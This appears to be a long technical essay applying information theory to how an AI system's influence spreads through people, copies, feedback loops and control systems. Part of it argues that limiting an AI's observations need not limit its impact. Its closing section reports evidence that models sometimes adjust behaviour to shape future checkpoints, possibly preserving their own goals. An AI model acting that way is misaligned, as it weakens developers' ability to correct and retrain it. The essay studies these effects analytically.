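Errors add up along any one line of descent, so after n rounds the total error has variance nσ². The average length of all the pieces in a round drifts much less. The first round adds the average of two errors, with variance σ²/2, the second adds the average of four, with variance σ²/4, and so on, so the total variance is always less than σ². If σ is 1 millimetre, a single piece in the twentieth round typically differs from the original by about 4.5 millimetres, but the average of all million or so pieces typically differs by only about 1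 millimetre.

If the original length came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the average permanently carries about 3.3 bits of information about that length. A single piece carries 1.3 bits after 20 rounds and 0.07 after 1,000. No step copies anything exactly, but the average changes less and less from round to round, so it becomes the conserved quantity that the theorem requires. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves an average of this kind.

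The string has no threshold because its errors do not weaken the signal. If each copyist also pulls the length towards some standard, so that only a fraction c of any deviation from it remains, the same calculation shows that the average keeps information about the original only if bc² > 1. Language models that pull every text towards their own style, as in the relay experiments, resemble such copyists. With c = 0.6, two copies per text are too few to preserve information about the original (bc² = 0.72), but three are enough (bc² = 1.08).

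### Guessing anything about the source

Mutual information is an average, so it can understate what an observer learns about one feature of the source. Maximal leakage, usually given as a logarithm, is the greatest factor by which seeing the output can raise an observer's chance of correctly guessing any function of the source. This factor equals the sum, over all outputs, of the largest probability that any input gives to that output. For the analyst who reverses one verdict in ten, the factor is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, which matches the rise from 50 to 90 percent in the chance of guessing the verdict.

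Dividing those largest probabilities by their sum gives a reference distribution for the output. No input can make any outcome more than 1.8 times as likely as it is under this reference. A limit on maximal leakage therefore caps probability ratios, as a quantilizer does, although the reference distribution isn't necessarily safe.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, bound this factor by removing the last node, much as Polyanskiy and Wu do. Write F(V) for the factor from the source to the nodes V that the observer already sees, and F(W) for the factor from a new node's parents to the new node W. Let τ be the Doeblin coefficient of the channel from the source to V and the parents of W together. Then

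F(V and W) ≤ F(V) × F(W) − (F(W) − 1) × τ

Without the last term, this is the older rule that the total leakage in bits is at most the sum of the individual leakages. The last term accounts for the share of the output that does not depend on the source.

Suppose one analyst reads the system's answer, another reads only a colleague's note about it, and each person reverses four verdicts in ten. Each step has a factor of 1.2 and τ is 0.8, so the new bound is 1.44 − 0.16 = 1.28, while the exact factor is 1.2. Multiplying 1.2 by the factor for the whole route through the colleague's note, 1.04, gives a slightly tighter bound of 1.25. If each person reverses only one verdict in ten, the new bound is 3.08, which is useless because no observation can more than double the chance of correctly guessing a fair yes or no.

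The bound also requires a condition to hold for both the channel into W and the combined channel from the source to V. In each channel, every output has a second-largest probability across the inputs, and these probabilities must add up to at most 1. Erasure channels and channels with only two inputs always meet this condition. A channel that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong values meets it if the right value is at least as likely as each wrong one. The condition fails for the analyst who recommends one of the two suppliers that the system did not name as worst, because the total is 1.5.

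Combining weak paths can break the second condition even if each path meets it alone. Suppose the system names one of ten suppliers, and each analyst repeats the name correctly 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the remaining nine at random. One analyst has a total of 0.78, but two together have 2.16, so the bound can't be used to add a third. This is a serious limitation for an AI system with many readers, because a bound is most useful when there are many weak paths.

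### Many copies and many readers

These network theorems aren't about AI, but the inference for a widely deployed system is fairly direct. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a choice made in training is like the root of a tree with millions of branches. The number of copies and readers matters as much as the noise on each path. At an error rate of 20 percent, a verdict is eventually lost if each person tells two others but persists if each tells three, because 2 × 0.36 is less than 1 and 3 × 0.36 is more than 1.

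Suppose a million people vote yes or no independently, and an AI system's advice raises each person's chance of voting yes from 50 to 50.1 percent. The divergence for each voter is about 0.000003 bits, which a study of individual users would probably not detect. But the expected number of yes votes rises by 1,000, while chance typically moves the total by only about 500, so the probability that yes wins rises from 50 to almost 98 percent.

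This calculation depends heavily on the voters being independent. Suppose the day's news also moves everyone's chance of voting yes up or down together, typically by a full percentage point. The system's shift of a tenth of a point then raises the probability that yes wins to only about 54 percent, because adding more voters does not average out the effect of the news.

Shared noise can also make the combined influence larger than the sum of the influences measured separately. Evans and colleagues cite a standard example in which two variables each carry no information about a third but together determine it. Suppose one analyst writes down the system's verdict, reversing it if a coin toss lands heads, and another writes down how the coin landed. A reader needs both documents to learn anything about the verdict, and can then work it out exactly. Measuring the two paths separately and adding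 the results would give zero bits instead of one.

The percolation bound still holds if the coin has its own node in the network, but the first analyst's coefficient must then describe the channel from the verdict and the coin together, and that coefficient is 1. Applying these bounds to a real population would require finding the causes that its members' errors share, then measuring how much information each step loses once those causes are known.

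## How intermediaries restore a fading signal

In the chains and trees so far, people passed on whatever they heard, including other people's mistakes. An intermediary who first compares several copies of a message can remove some of those mistakes. If the noise at each step is low enough, a signal repaired this way can survive any number of steps.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics*, John von Neumann discussed how to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. One of his examples is a memory cell that stores a bit by sending it round a loop, and flips it with probability ε on each trip. The trips form a chain of binary symmetric channels, so the stored information fades. Von Neumann thought irrelevant results were a bigger problem than incorrect ones, because the cell's final state hardly depends on the bit originally stored.

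His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two are then wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The component that takes the vote also errs with probability ε, so the error after the vote is

x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If ε = 0.05 and the starting signal has no errors, the error rate after each of the first three votes is 0.05, 0.057 and 0.058, and it settles near 0.059. With plain copying at the same noise level, the error rate reaches 0.44 after twenty steps, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss.

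| Error rate of each step | Error after 20 plain copies | Long-run error with a vote of three at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 44% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 15% | almost 50% | 31% |
| 17% | almost 50% | 50% |

The repair fails completely once ε reaches 1/6. Suppose only a faint signal is left, so each copy is right with probability ½ + s for some small s. The vote raises s to about 1.5s, and the noise in the voting component then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The signal recovers only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε must be below 1/6.

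Restoring a signal by voting among three copies doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the three together carry more information than any one of them. But voting this way at each of twenty steps requires 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, correct copies of the original message. Von Neumann's first general construction also roughly tripled in size with every extra step, and he called it impractical.

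His better method carries each message on a bundle of many lines. At regular intervals, a "restoring organ" splits every line into three, shuffles the results and takes the majority of each new group of three. This reduces the share of wrong lines from 21 percent, for example, to about 12 percent, and keeps the bundle the same size. The shuffling is essential because three lines that come from the same line share its error, so a vote among them would correct nothing. This method needs far fewer gates. According to Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, a circuit of N gates has to grow only by a factor of about log N.

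### How much noise is too much

A gate is a component that calculates one bit from a few others. Von Neumann showed that one particular design fails above 1/6, whereas Evans and Schulman found a noise level above which every design fails. They applied their sum over paths to circuits whose gates have k inputs. As in the trees of copies, each extra layer multiplies the sum by at most a fixed factor, here k(1 − 2ε)², and the signal is lost if this factor is below 1. The threshold is therefore

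ε = (1 − 1/√k)/2

or about 0.211 for k = 3.

The same argument shows how deep a circuit must be. Suppose its output depends on n input bits and has to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a full proof that the number of layers d satisfies

d ≥ log(n(1 − h(δ))) / log(k(1 − 2ε)²)

as long as k(1 − 2ε)² is above 1. Take 1,000 inputs, three-input gates and an output that must be right three times in four. Perfect gates need at least 7 layers, gates that err 10 percent of the time need at least 9, and gates that err 20 percent of the time need at least 69. It may seem odd that a noisier circuit should need more layers, since each layer adds noise. But when gates have few inputs, only extra layers can provide more paths.

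At or beyond the threshold, 1 − h(δ) can't exceed 1/n. With 1,000 inputs, no circuit could then guarantee a correct answer more than about 52 percent of the time. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) concludes that preserving even a fixed amount of information through very noisy gates may require either a shallow circuit or exponentially many copies.

This leaves a gap between 1/6 and 0.211, partly because the two results cover different circuits. Unger (2007) recounts in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that Hajek and Weller proved 1/6 is the exact threshold for three-input formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman's bound also covers circuits that reuse outputs.

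The gap matches the information lost in a majority vote. A 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote, but both produce the same output. When a signal is faint, its information is proportional to s². Three copies together carry 3s², while the result of the vote carries (1.5s)² = 2.25s², so a quarter of the information is lost. Setting 3(1 − 2ε)² equal to 1 gives ε ≈ 0.211, and setting 2.25(1 − 2ε)² equal to 1 gives exactly ε = 1/6. When Sun wrote, it was still unknown whether a better circuit of three-input gates could work between these two values.

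Majority votes tolerate more noise when they have more inputs. With 101 inputs, Sun's formula for majority gates gives a noise threshold of 43.8 percent, compared with Evans and Schulman's 45.0 percent. Sun also calculates how many inputs are enough to reach a target error rate. For example, 55 readers bring the overall error below 2 percent if each reader is wrong 30 percent of the time and the person counting the votes is wrong 1 percent of the time.

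For two-input gates, Unger proved that the threshold for formulas is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 percent, and conjectured that it also holds for circuits that reuse outputs. The proof was difficult because influence sometimes grows at a noisy gate. In one of Unger's examples, an input bit shifts the probabilities of two intermediate bits by 10 percentage points each. When a gate that fails one time in ten combines them, the probability of its output shifts by 12.8 points. Unger had to show that such gains can't continue from gate to gate.

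Calculating is harder than preserving a bit. Copies of one bit should agree, so a vote among them can remove errors, but the inputs to a calculation may differ even when all of them are correct. Von Neumann's proof that calculation is possible covered only ε below 0.0073, and later work raised this limit to 1/6.

Messages with more possible values are easier to repair, just as they survive better in trees. Tan and colleagues show that when errors are spread evenly over q − 1 wrong values, votes with enough inputs tolerate error rates up to (q − 1)/q. If each person who repeats one of ten suppliers' names is wrong 85 percent of the time, the right name still turns up 15 percent of the time and each wrong name only about 9 percent. A symbol that means "error" also helps, raising the error rate that two-input gates can tolerate from 8.9 percent to 16.7 percent. An analyst who can answer "unclear"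 instead of guessing might help a company in the same way. Lee and colleagues derive lower bounds on the errors of circuits whose gates use more than two values.

### Layers of people who compare notes

Von Neumann assumed many clean copies of the original bit, but an AI system's verdict may start as a single copy and reach everyone else through noisy channels. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy study this situation in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*. In their model, each person in layer k receives a bit from each of d randomly chosen people in the previous layer and combines the received bits by a fixed rule. Each channel flips its bit with probability δ.

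For d = 3, the fate of the bit depends on the noise and on how quickly the layers widen:

| Noise on each line | People in layer k | What happens to the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | At least a certain constant times log k | Survives indefinitely with majority votes |
| Any level above zero | At most log k / (3 log(1/(2δ))) | Disappears under every rule |
| Between 1/6 and 0.211 | Slower than exponential growth | Disappears with majority votes; other rules are unsettled |
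| Above 0.211 | Slower than exponential growth | Disappears under every rule |

A layer width proportional to log k is enough for the bit to cross k layers, so doubling the width squares the number of layers it can cross. In a tree, by contrast, the number of people has to grow exponentially with k. If everyone listens to the entire previous layer, a width proportional to the square root of log k is enough.

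The layers have to keep widening because noise can occasionally wipe out the signal across a whole layer. As with the analyst's errors, flipping a message with probability δ is equivalent to replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2δ. If a layer has L people with three lines each, all the lines carry coin tosses at once with probability (2δ)³ᴸ, and no signal gets past that layer. When the layers are as narrow as in the second row of the table, this probability is at least 1/k in layer k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the signal is certain to be lost eventually.

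In a layered network with an error rate below the threshold, repair also makes a single person's value enough to guess the original bit better than chance, however far that person is from the source. In a tree, only the crowd's average reveals the bit. If each line in the layered network errs 5 percent of the time, typically only about 1 percent of the people in a wide layer hold the wrong value.

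Wide layers aren't enough to preserve the bit if people listen only to their neighbours. The same researchers studied a triangular grid in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*. Layer k has k + 1 people, far more than log k, and most people hear from the two nearest people in the layer before. The bit disappears at any noise level above zero if everyone reports yes only when both messages are yes, or if everyone reports whether the two messages differ. The researchers conjecture that no rule shared by everyone can preserve the bit on such a grid, but that one should in three dimensions.

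The likely reason is that mistakes cluster. Someone at the edge of a large group that holds the wrong value hears one version from one side and another from the other, and can't tell which is correct. Random connections break up these clusters, much as von Neumann's shuffling separates lines that share an error. By the same reasoning, an organization may preserve a message less well if people consult only their own team than if they consult colleagues at random.

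### Relays that wait for repeats

A single relay can also repair a message by hearing it several times. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, and each mishears a verdict one time in ten. If each person hears the verdict once and passes it on, practically no information about it reaches the end. But if each person hears it 19 times and passes on the version they heard most often, the verdict arrives wrong less than half a percent of the time.

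The strong data processing inequality still holds, but it now applies to the whole series of repetitions as one channel. Ten uses of a channel with coefficient 0.64 have a combined coefficient of at most 1 − 0.36¹⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

Longer lines need more repetitions because the message can fail in more places. With simple repetition, the number per link has to grow with the logarithm of the line's length, so the total time grows slightly faster than the length. Better methods keep the total time proportional to the length. The highest possible ratio of links crossed to time taken is the information velocity, a term Yury Polyanskiy coined in 2015.

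An earlier method by Rajagopalan and Schulman kept the time proportional to the length, but required exponential computation. Ling and Scarlett (2021), in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, found a much simpler one. Most relays forward each bit immediately. Every fourth relay waits for three bits, takes the majority and sends the result three times. Every sixteenth relay waits for nine bits, takes the majority of each group of three, then takes the majority of those results and sends it nine times. Every sixty-fourth waits for 27 bits, and so on.

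Errors don't build up from one level to the next. Let e be the chance that a block of bits goes wrong between two relays at the same level. A block at the next level contains three such blocks, and each crosses four such stretches, so each fails with probability at most 4e. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, which has probability at most 3(4e)² = 48e². If e is at most 1/48, so is 48e², and the error probability therefore stays at or below 1/48 at every higher level.

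The average wait stays short because long waits are rare. At most one relay in 4ˡ waits for 3ˡ bits, so the average wait per relay is at most 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4 time steps. On noisier links, relays first repeat every bit enough times to bring its error below 1/48, so the method works at any error rate below one half.

At an error rate of 10 percent, Ling and Scarlett's bounds imply that the fastest method takes between 1.6 and 52 time steps per link on a long line. When errors are very rare, the information velocity can exceed the channel's capacity, because moving one bit quickly doesn't require sending many bits per second. Every relay has to know the protocol and its own place in the line. This is easy to arrange in a computer network but unusual in an office.

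Erasure channels are easier to analyse because each relay can keep sending the last bit it received. If a link loses a fraction ε of transmissions, the bit takes an average of 1/(1 − ε) steps to cross it. The velocity is therefore 1 − ε, and no method can do better.

Chen and Wang proved in *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* (2026) that longer messages can travel just as fast if their length grows somewhat more slowly than the square root of the number of links. The source repeats each bit for a while before starting on the next. Over k links, a bit's arrival time typically varies by an amount proportional to √k, so repeating each bit for slightly longer than that prevents the next one from overtaking it. If there are few enough bits, the total delay this adds is negligible compared with the time to cross k links.

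With 36 percent of transmissions lost, the velocity is 0.64. This is also Ling and Scarlett's upper limit for a channel that flips one bit in ten, as expected from the earlier comparison of the two channels. The exact velocity for channels that flip bits is still unknown, even when the message is a single bit.

### Digital copies and human memory

Computers constantly repair signals because, as Gács (1986) points out, information stored anywhere during a computation is subject to decay. A memory chip or network cable represents a bit by one of two well-separated signal levels, and when a level drifts, circuits push it back towards the nearer of the two. Error-correcting codes then fix most of the remaining mistakes. The repair equipment can also be faulty, but MIT News reported in 2011 that Lav Varshney had shown that some of the most common codes still transmit information faithfully when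 the decoding circuits make errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that each digital copy still flips a bit with probability 10⁻¹⁵ after this repair. The coefficient for one copy is (1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁵)², so the bound after n successive copies is about e^(−4n × 10⁻¹⁵). It falls to one half after about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ copies, which would take more than five million years at one copy per second.

A copy of a model weights file is more likely to contain an error than a copy of a single bit. At the same error rate per bit, about one in 125 copies of a one-terabyte file would contain a flipped bit. But the recipient can check the copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original file's contents, and request another copy if they don't match. Errors then need not accumulate from copy to copy.

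These theorems therefore hardly limit the spread of files, code or model weights. Access controls, storage space and people's choices about what to copy limit it far more than copying errors do. A message that prompts its recipients to copy it can even supply the extra copies needed to repair errors.

Influence that has to pass through unaided human memory or judgement is different, although the sources on noisy circuits and relays don't measure how people retell things. Suppose the AI system's verdict passes through 1,000 digital copies, a manager who acts from memory and reverses one verdict in ten, and 1,000 digital copies of the manager's decision. The coefficient for all 2,001 steps is 0.64, practically the same as for the manager alone.

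People can repair the signal too. If three managers independently remember the verdict and vote on what it was, the result is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, and the coefficient rises from 0.64 to 0.89. But if they examine the supplier's accounts themselves and vote on their findings, the vote corrects errors in their reading of the accounts, and the AI system's verdict may have no effect.

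## What feedback and repeated action change

With feedback, a system observes the results of its actions and uses them to choose its next one. An AI system that works with an analyst can usually tell whether the analyst understood a message, because it sees the follow-up questions, and it can adjust its next message to suit. A relay can repeat a message 19 times without any information about whether anyone understood it.

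### Many uses of a weak channel

Suppose each message passes through a channel with coefficient η, and the system sees every output before it chooses the next input. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that after n uses, the coefficient from whatever the system wants to convey to all the outputs together is at most

1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

Their network theorem gives the same limit for n parallel channels, so seeing the results doesn't raise it.

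With η = 0.05, a single message has little influence, but the limit rises to 0.40 after 10 messages and 0.994 after 100. An assistant that sends an analyst 20 messages a day reaches 100 in a working week.

The actual influence can grow nearly as fast, even if the system only repeats itself and gets no feedback. A binary symmetric channel that reverses about 39 percent of verdicts has a coefficient of 0.05. If the system sends the same verdict 101 times through this channel and the analyst believes the majority, the analyst ends up with the wrong verdict only about 1 percent of the time. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the true coefficient for repeated uses of this channel also approaches 1 exponentially, though it takes roughly twice as many uses as the bound implies.

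A test of one message can't support a claim about a long conversation. The bound assumes that η holds at every use, whatever the analyst has already heard, but an analyst who comes to trust the system may have a higher coefficient for the hundredth message than for the first. Repeating a message doesn't help an analyst who misreads the same technical term every time.

Feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, meaning one whose noise on each use is independent of the past. Shannon published this result in 1956, and Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* restates it. Given the current input, the channel's output doesn't depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Each use therefore adds at most C bits, the capacity, to the information the outputs carry about the sender's message, however much the sender knows about earlier outputs,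 and n uses add at most nC bits.

Feedback makes the capacity much easier to reach. On a channel that loses 36 percent of messages, a sender who can see the losses can simply repeat each message until it arrives. This delivers 0.64 messages per use, the most any code could achieve.

But capacity is a rate, so the total information a channel can carry grows with the number of uses. The channel that reverses 39 percent of verdicts has a capacity of 0.036 bits per use. A thousand uses can carry about 36 bits, and a million uses about 36,000. A rule that limits the bits in each message therefore doesn't limit the total unless it also limits the number of messages.

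### What an observed bit is worth

Feedback matters more when an action has to fit the state of the world. For example, suppose a lamp has a single button that switches it between on and off. Someone in another room who doesn't know whether the lamp is on can't make sure it ends up off.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much such knowledge can be worth. Let X be the state of the world before the action, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. An open-loop controller chooses without any information about X, while a closed-loop controller lets its choice depend on what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd measure control by the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), because nobody can hold something in a chosen state without making its state more predictable. Their theorem is

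ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve. Each bit of observation therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) contains a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the closed-loop controller takes some action c. On those occasions it does just what an open-loop controller that always takes c would do, except that it starts from a narrower range of states. The entropy can therefore fall by at most ΔH(open). Averaging over all the actions gives

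H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open)

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its state has one bit of entropy. Pressing the button without looking leaves the entropy at one bit, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that sees the lamp and presses only when it is on reduces the entropy from one bit to zero, using one bit of observation. If the controller misjudges the lamp one time in ten, its observation provides 0.531 bits of information about the lamp. The lamp then ends up off 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy, so the reduction again equals the information the controller observed.

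Controllers can also waste information. If the lamp is on one time in five, the same faulty observation carries 0.358 bits but reduces the entropy by only 0.253 bits, an efficiency of about 71 percent.

A lamp with a separate "off" button is different, because anyone can turn it off without looking. ΔH(open) is then one bit, and the controller needs no information. So the theorem doesn't protect against anything a single blind action can bring about.

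### The password that refuted a conjecture

Wentworth asked a similar question about optimization, and conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. This can be made precise by giving the system a randomly chosen goal, letting it observe part of the world and act, and calculating the mutual information between the goal and the outcome. The maximum over all strategies measures how much choice the system has over the outcome. The lamp fits the conjecture. A system that can't see the lamp has no control over its final state, but observing one bit (whether the lamp is on) gives it one bit of choice (whether the lamp ends up on or off).

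Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from a reader's earlier attempts. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the output is zero. A system that has to guess the password gets its message through about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so it can convey only about a billionth of a bit on average. A system that has observed the password can convey a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add almost a million bits of optimization.

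This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, partly because entropy doesn't measure choice. A system that has to guess the password outputs zero almost every time, so its output has hardly any entropy that knowing the password could remove.

The apparent conflict is greater with a different lock. Suppose the password protects a million random bits of memory, and anyone who enters it can overwrite them all with zeros. A system that has observed the 50-bit password can remove a million bits of entropy, while one that guesses removes about a billionth of a bit on average.

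The theorem still holds because ΔH(open) is a maximum over all starting distributions, including ones that differ from the actual one. In one of these, the memory is random but the password is always the same. An open-loop controller that always enters this password removes a million bits, so ΔH(open) is a million bits and the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits.

The proof requires this generous maximum because, once the controller has observed the password, it acts from a narrower distribution in which the password is fixed, and a given action may achieve far more from there. Touchette and Lloyd point this out, but *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) states their inequality using the best open-loop result from the actual starting distribution. The memory lock violates the inequality in that form, because the system gains a million bits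 from 50.

Limiting what an AI system observes doesn't by itself limit what it can do. To rely on such a limit for safety, one also has to know that the few bits the system does observe aren't enough to let it cause a large effect.

Changing the comparison restores a limit of N bits. *Do-Divergence*, an essay about a theorem of that name, compares a system with a version of itself that takes each action as often as the original does but ignores its observations when choosing. The essay proves that the KL divergence between the two versions' outcome distributions is at most the mutual information between actions and observations. The two versions differ only in how actions depend on observations, so the divergence over observations, actions and outcomes together is exactly that mutual information. By the data processing inequality, the divergence over outcomes alone can't be larger.

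The essay applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door to collect gas molecules on one side of a box. If the demon operates the door at random, each molecule is equally likely to end up on either side. Collecting all n molecules on one side therefore takes about n bits of divergence, and the demon's actions must carry at least n bits of information about what it observed.

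In the password case, suppose the system has one particular message to send. It always succeeds. The version that ignores its observations sends the same message with a random password, so it succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries. The divergence is 50 bits, which equals the number of bits observed. The million bits come from the message, which both versions can write, and the password only determines whether it gets through.

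Operators could approximate this comparison, for example by simulating what would have happened if a trading program had placed each day's orders on another, randomly chosen day. The difference would show how much the program's influence depends on reacting to the market, but not how much influence its orders would have at random times.

### Learning by acting

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers a single action. One way to extend it to many steps is to add up the information the controller has at each step, but Bania calls the resulting theorem "very weak". That theorem guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action.

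Touchette and Lloyd suggested a version that conditions every quantity on the controller's past actions, so that each step counts only what is new. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, describe similar accounting for physical systems. The entropy reduction due to information over M steps is

Σ I(Cₖ; Xₖ | C₁, …, Cₖ₋₁)

Only new information adds to this sum. If a controller reads an accurate thermometer twice before the room's temperature changes, the second reading adds nothing.

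Entropy is also a poor guide to performance. Cao and Feito discuss a device that moves microscopic particles by switching a force field on and off. Information about the particles lets the device move them faster, and the increase in speed is at most a constant times √I, where I is the information gained per step. The limit for a hundredth of a bit is a tenth of the limit for a full bit, so a little information may increase the speed substantially. The limit on the extra power output, by contrast, is proportional to I. Cao and Feito listed the limits on other kinds of performance as an open problem.

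Bania proved a more general result for any cost that a controller tries to reduce. The advantage of feedback over the best open-loop strategy is at most a function of the mutual information between the controller's actions and the system's states, and this function is zero when the information is zero. Under further assumptions, the advantage is at most a constant times the information, but the constant depends on the system and can be very large.

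A system can also act in order to learn. In one of Bania's examples, an object is one unit from its target and the controller may push it twice. The controller doesn't know whether a push moves the object forwards or backwards. If the two directions are equally likely, the best strategy without feedback is to leave the object alone. A controller with feedback can give it a small push, observe which way it moves, and use the second push to move it exactly to the target.

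The first push gives the controller one bit of information that it couldn't have gotten by watching. Similarly, an AI system could try wording its advice in two ways and see which one the manager follows. A test that measures only what a system knows at the start will therefore underestimate what the system can achieve over many rounds.

### Control that needs constant information

Repeated action leaves some limits in place. Some systems drift away from a chosen state unless something keeps correcting them, and controlling them requires a steady supply of information.

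Let X be the distance between some quantity and its target. In a simple model,

Xₜ₊₁ = λXₜ + Uₜ + Wₜ

where λ is the factor by which errors grow in each step, U is the controller's correction and W is a disturbance. If |λ| is greater than 1, the quantity is unstable. The data-rate theorem states that a controller then needs more than log₂|λ| bits of information per step to keep X within bounds.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that X lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later, the interval has grown to |λ|L. With R new bits, the controller can distinguish 2ᴿ parts of this interval, which reduces the width to |λ|L/2ᴿ at best. The uncertainty stops growing only if 2ᴿ is at least |λ|. Because the disturbance widens the interval a little further, 2ᴿ must be slightly larger than |λ|.

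Sahai and Mitter illustrate the theorem with λ = 3/2 and a disturbance of at most 1/2 in either direction. In each step, the controller learns only whether X is positive. This is one bit, more than the required log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585. Suppose X is between −2 and 2. If it is positive, the next step would put it between −0.5 and 3.5 without correction. The controller subtracts 1.5, which puts it back between −2 and 2. The same argument works for negative values, so one bit per step keeps X in this range forever.

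If the information stops, control soon fails. With λ = 3/2, an error of 1 exceeds 57 after ten steps and 3,300 after twenty, even without further disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd ran a similar test on the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour. They turned on a feedback controller at step 50, which kept the value near an unstable point at about 0.7355. The chaos returned as soon as they turned the controller off at step 150.

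If several quantities are unstable, the controller needs the sum of the rates each would require alone, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. Controlling a million independent quantities that each grow by half every step would require about 585,000 bits per step.

These results assume that the controller's sensors measure the system perfectly and that only the link to the controller has a limited rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to the sensors. If the sensors supply less information than the system's growth requires, no processing can make up for the shortfall. Even the minimum may not be enough, because an uncertainty can have low entropy and still include a small chance of a huge error.

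Noisy channels have to meet a stricter requirement. Shannon's capacity allows long delays for a code to correct its mistakes, but a controller can't wait because every uncorrected error keeps growing. Sahai and Mitter show that the probability of still decoding an old message incorrectly must fall fast enough to outpace this growth. They call the highest rate at which a channel can achieve this its anytime capacity.

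For example, suppose each message gives the controller the exact value of X, but the channel loses half the messages. The probability of losing k messages in a row is 1/2ᵏ. With λ = 3/2, the squared error grows by a factor of 2.25ᵏ during those k losses. The product of the two, 1.125ᵏ, grows without limit, so the average squared error also grows without limit, even though each message that arrives can carry any number of bits. If the channel loses only 36 percent of messages, the product is 0.81ᵏ and the average stays bounded.

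Successful control can also hide how much information it uses. An outside observer sees a steady quantity that is easy to describe, but Sahai and Mitter show that the controller still needs a channel good enough to communicate the unstable quantity that would exist without control. So a calm market isn't evidence that whoever keeps it calm needs little information.

The theorem has exceptions. Sahai and Mitter mention a case with λ = 4 in which the disturbance is always +1 or −1. One bit per step is then enough, even though log₂ 4 = 2, because the controller only has to learn which disturbance occurred. Nonlinear systems are harder to analyse. *Invariance Properties* stresses that keeping such a system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from any starting state are different problems, whereas for linear systems one formula covers all three. Markets and organizations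 are nonlinear, so applying the theorem to an AI system that tries to control them is an extrapolation.

If the extrapolation holds, cutting off a system's observations would eventually end its control over anything unstable. But the rate of information it needs is usually tiny. If deviations in a market doubled every day, slightly more than one bit a day could be enough to control them, and a daily price report supplies more than that. The limit matters mainly when the system is almost completely cut off or has to control a huge number of unstable quantities at once. It also applies only to keeping unstable quantities steady, because a system can upset them without observing them.

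### Influence on successor models

Training creates a slower loop, because developers can train new models on text and code that earlier models wrote. The loop is shorter in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions during training help determine how its own weights change.

A model can have this influence without intending it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will have a large influence on later, more powerful ones, even though developers write their guidelines for the near future. OpenAI writes its model specification for zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution for Claude.

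The bound for repeated use gives little protection here. Suppose one document in the training data has a coefficient of one in a million for some feature of the next model's behaviour. The limit is then about 0.095 for 100,000 such documents from the same earlier model, and 0.99995 for ten million.

Some models appear to take this loop into account. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of its effect on future checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. They sometimes describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model might reason this way to protect goals its developers want, but it could also protect bad ones.

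The evidence suggests that a model can connect its present actions with the behaviour of later models, but it doesn't show that any later model turned out differently as a result. To measure that effect, developers would have to train a successor twice, once with the episodes in which the model reasoned this way and once with episodes from a reference model that didn't, and compare the results. There might be no difference if the developers' training would have produced the same goals anyway.

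A model may also be able to explain what an action would cause without using that information when it chooses what to do. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* makes this distinction and cites some evidence from recent incidents that this happens.

Occasional reasoning of this kind could still have a cumulative effect, because the same weights produce every episode and may push in the same direction each time. But a model usually can't observe the successor it has helped to shape. Unless later models continue its efforts, the model resembles an open-loop controller and can't correct for changes developers make afterwards.

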